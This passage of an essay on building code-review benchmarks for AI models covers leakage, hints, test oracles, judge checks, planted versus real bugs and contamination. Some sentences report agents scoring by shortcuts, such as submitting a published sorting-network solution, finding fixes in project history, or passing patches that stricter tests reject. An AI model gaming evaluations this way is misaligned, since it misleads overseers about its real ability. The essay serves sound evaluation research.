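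Next, the builder deletes the project's later history and blocks internet access so that solutions don't leak. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing future history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 57.5% to 50.6%, while several other models' scores barely changed. Leaks can therefore affect rankings as well as scores. When Dan and colleagues closed leaks in the same benchmark, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes, so chance can't explain the drop.

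Hints that a real reviewer would also have are harder to handle. In one case from *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), a bug description mentioned an earlier issue, and the agent found the fix by searching the project's history for that issue's number. A developer would have done the same. That benchmark's builders normally delete all history, while CRBugBench keeps the history before the change under review.

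Removing every hint also changes the sample. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that 31.7% of benchmark issues named a file that needed fixing. Excluding these issues, and similar ones in a comparison group, removed about half of the matched pairs, and the remaining issues were much shorter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that hints can stay if real requests contain them too. For the review benchmark, that means keeping the author's original description of the change and removing anything people added after they found the bug.

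The correct versions show whether a model detects the bug or flags any similar code. The ordinary changes measure false alarms, but someone has to check each alarm, because the model may have found a real bug that nobody had reported. *Sphinx* (2026), another review benchmark, also includes bug-free changes, but they make up only 10% of its items.

The oracle in this benchmark is the list of known bugs and a judge that matches comments to them. Where possible, the builder should write a test for each bug that fails on the faulty version and passes on the correct one. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar check to patches that had passed the original tests in five coding benchmarks. One agent wrote new tests from each task's instructions and kept only those that the reference solution passed. Another agent discarded tests that demanded more than the instructions did.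 Of 4,487 passing patches, 34.4% failed at least one remaining test, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. This method examines only passing patches, so it can't identify correct patches that the original tests rejected.

The judge needs checking too. In a sample of 60 comments from CR-Bench-v2, one judge model agreed with the majority of three developers only 71.7% of the time. Another easy check is to submit a reviewer that only repeats each change's description as its comment, and confirm that it scores zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes how an agent that merely repeated its instructions exposed real defects in a company's benchmark.

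To check realism, judges compare real bugs with planted ones. Some pairs include an obviously artificial bug as a positive control. An equivalence test with a five-point margin needs about 860 independent judgements, far more than 50 pairs can provide, so the builder should test several hundred bugs made by the same method and draw the 50 from those.

Suppose a model finds 30 of the 50 real bugs and 40 of the 50 planted ones. A combined score of 70% would hide that it found only 60% of the real bugs. With only 50 real bugs in the sample, the model's true rate on real bugs could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

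If the model also raises false alarms on 10 of the 50 ordinary changes, its precision across the real bugs and ordinary changes is 75%. Its precision would fall to 25% if only one in ten of the company's changes contained a bug.

The builder can also reweight the score on real bugs to match the company's own mix of bugs. In CRBugBench, 46.1% of the public bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 22.8% of the private ones. A model that found 80% of visible bugs and 50% of the others would score 64% with the public mix and 57% with the private one. Measured scores fell by up to 25.5 points on the private tasks, and Yang and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the gap to visibility. Reweighting by visibility alone would therefore have left most of the gap unexplained, which is a good reason for a company to use its own bugs where it can.

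### What careful selection costs

Contamination remains a risk for real bugs from public projects. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added footnotes about memorisation to their SWE-Bench Pro scores. Private bugs avoid this problem, so Airbnb's items and CRBugBench's private tasks are probably among the least contaminated available. However, outsiders can't check the quality of private items.

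Filters that keep only checkable items also remove some of the ambiguity of real work. CRBugBench excludes bug reports that consist only of a screenshot or a single line. It traces bugs using the lines that a fix changed or deleted, so it can't trace a bug whose fix only adds a missing check. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri excluded vulnerabilities from their review set if no single change caused them, as when one change adds unsafe code that is switched off and another switches it on. Such bugs may be especially hard for a reviewer to catch, because each change looks harmless by itself.

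When models label benchmark items, their errors can end up in the benchmark. CRBugBench used models to determine which reports described bugs, which changes had caused them and whether reviewers had found them. If a model misses a subtle bug, it may drop that bug from the benchmark, and similar models then score higher because they aren't tested on it. Checking a sample of the finished items can't reveal this, so people would also have to check a sample of the rejected ones.

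### When to keep planted bugs

Planted bugs are still useful for finding out why a model fails. In CRBugBench, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the change as for other bugs, after adjustment for size, severity and several other properties. But the two groups may differ in other, unmeasured ways. A benchmark builder could find out whether visibility explains the difference by planting the same bug twice, once with all the relevant code in the change and once with part of it in another file.

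Planted bugs can also supply new items when a model may already have the answers to existing ones. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to search for the shortest way to sort 16 inputs with a fixed set of comparisons. The agent got full marks by submitting a published solution. The paper recommends using new or unpublished problems. For code review, a bug planted in an unpublished change is one such problem, and the builder can make another if it leaks.

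Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri plan to enlarge their collection and suggest planting vulnerabilities as one way to do it. Security engineers would write insecure pull requests for real projects but never merge them. The responsible change would be known from the start, so nobody would have to identify it afterward, the step that limited their review set to 40 items. The new items would reflect the engineers' ideas of how mistakes happen, so scores on them should be kept separate from scores on accidental vulnerabilities.
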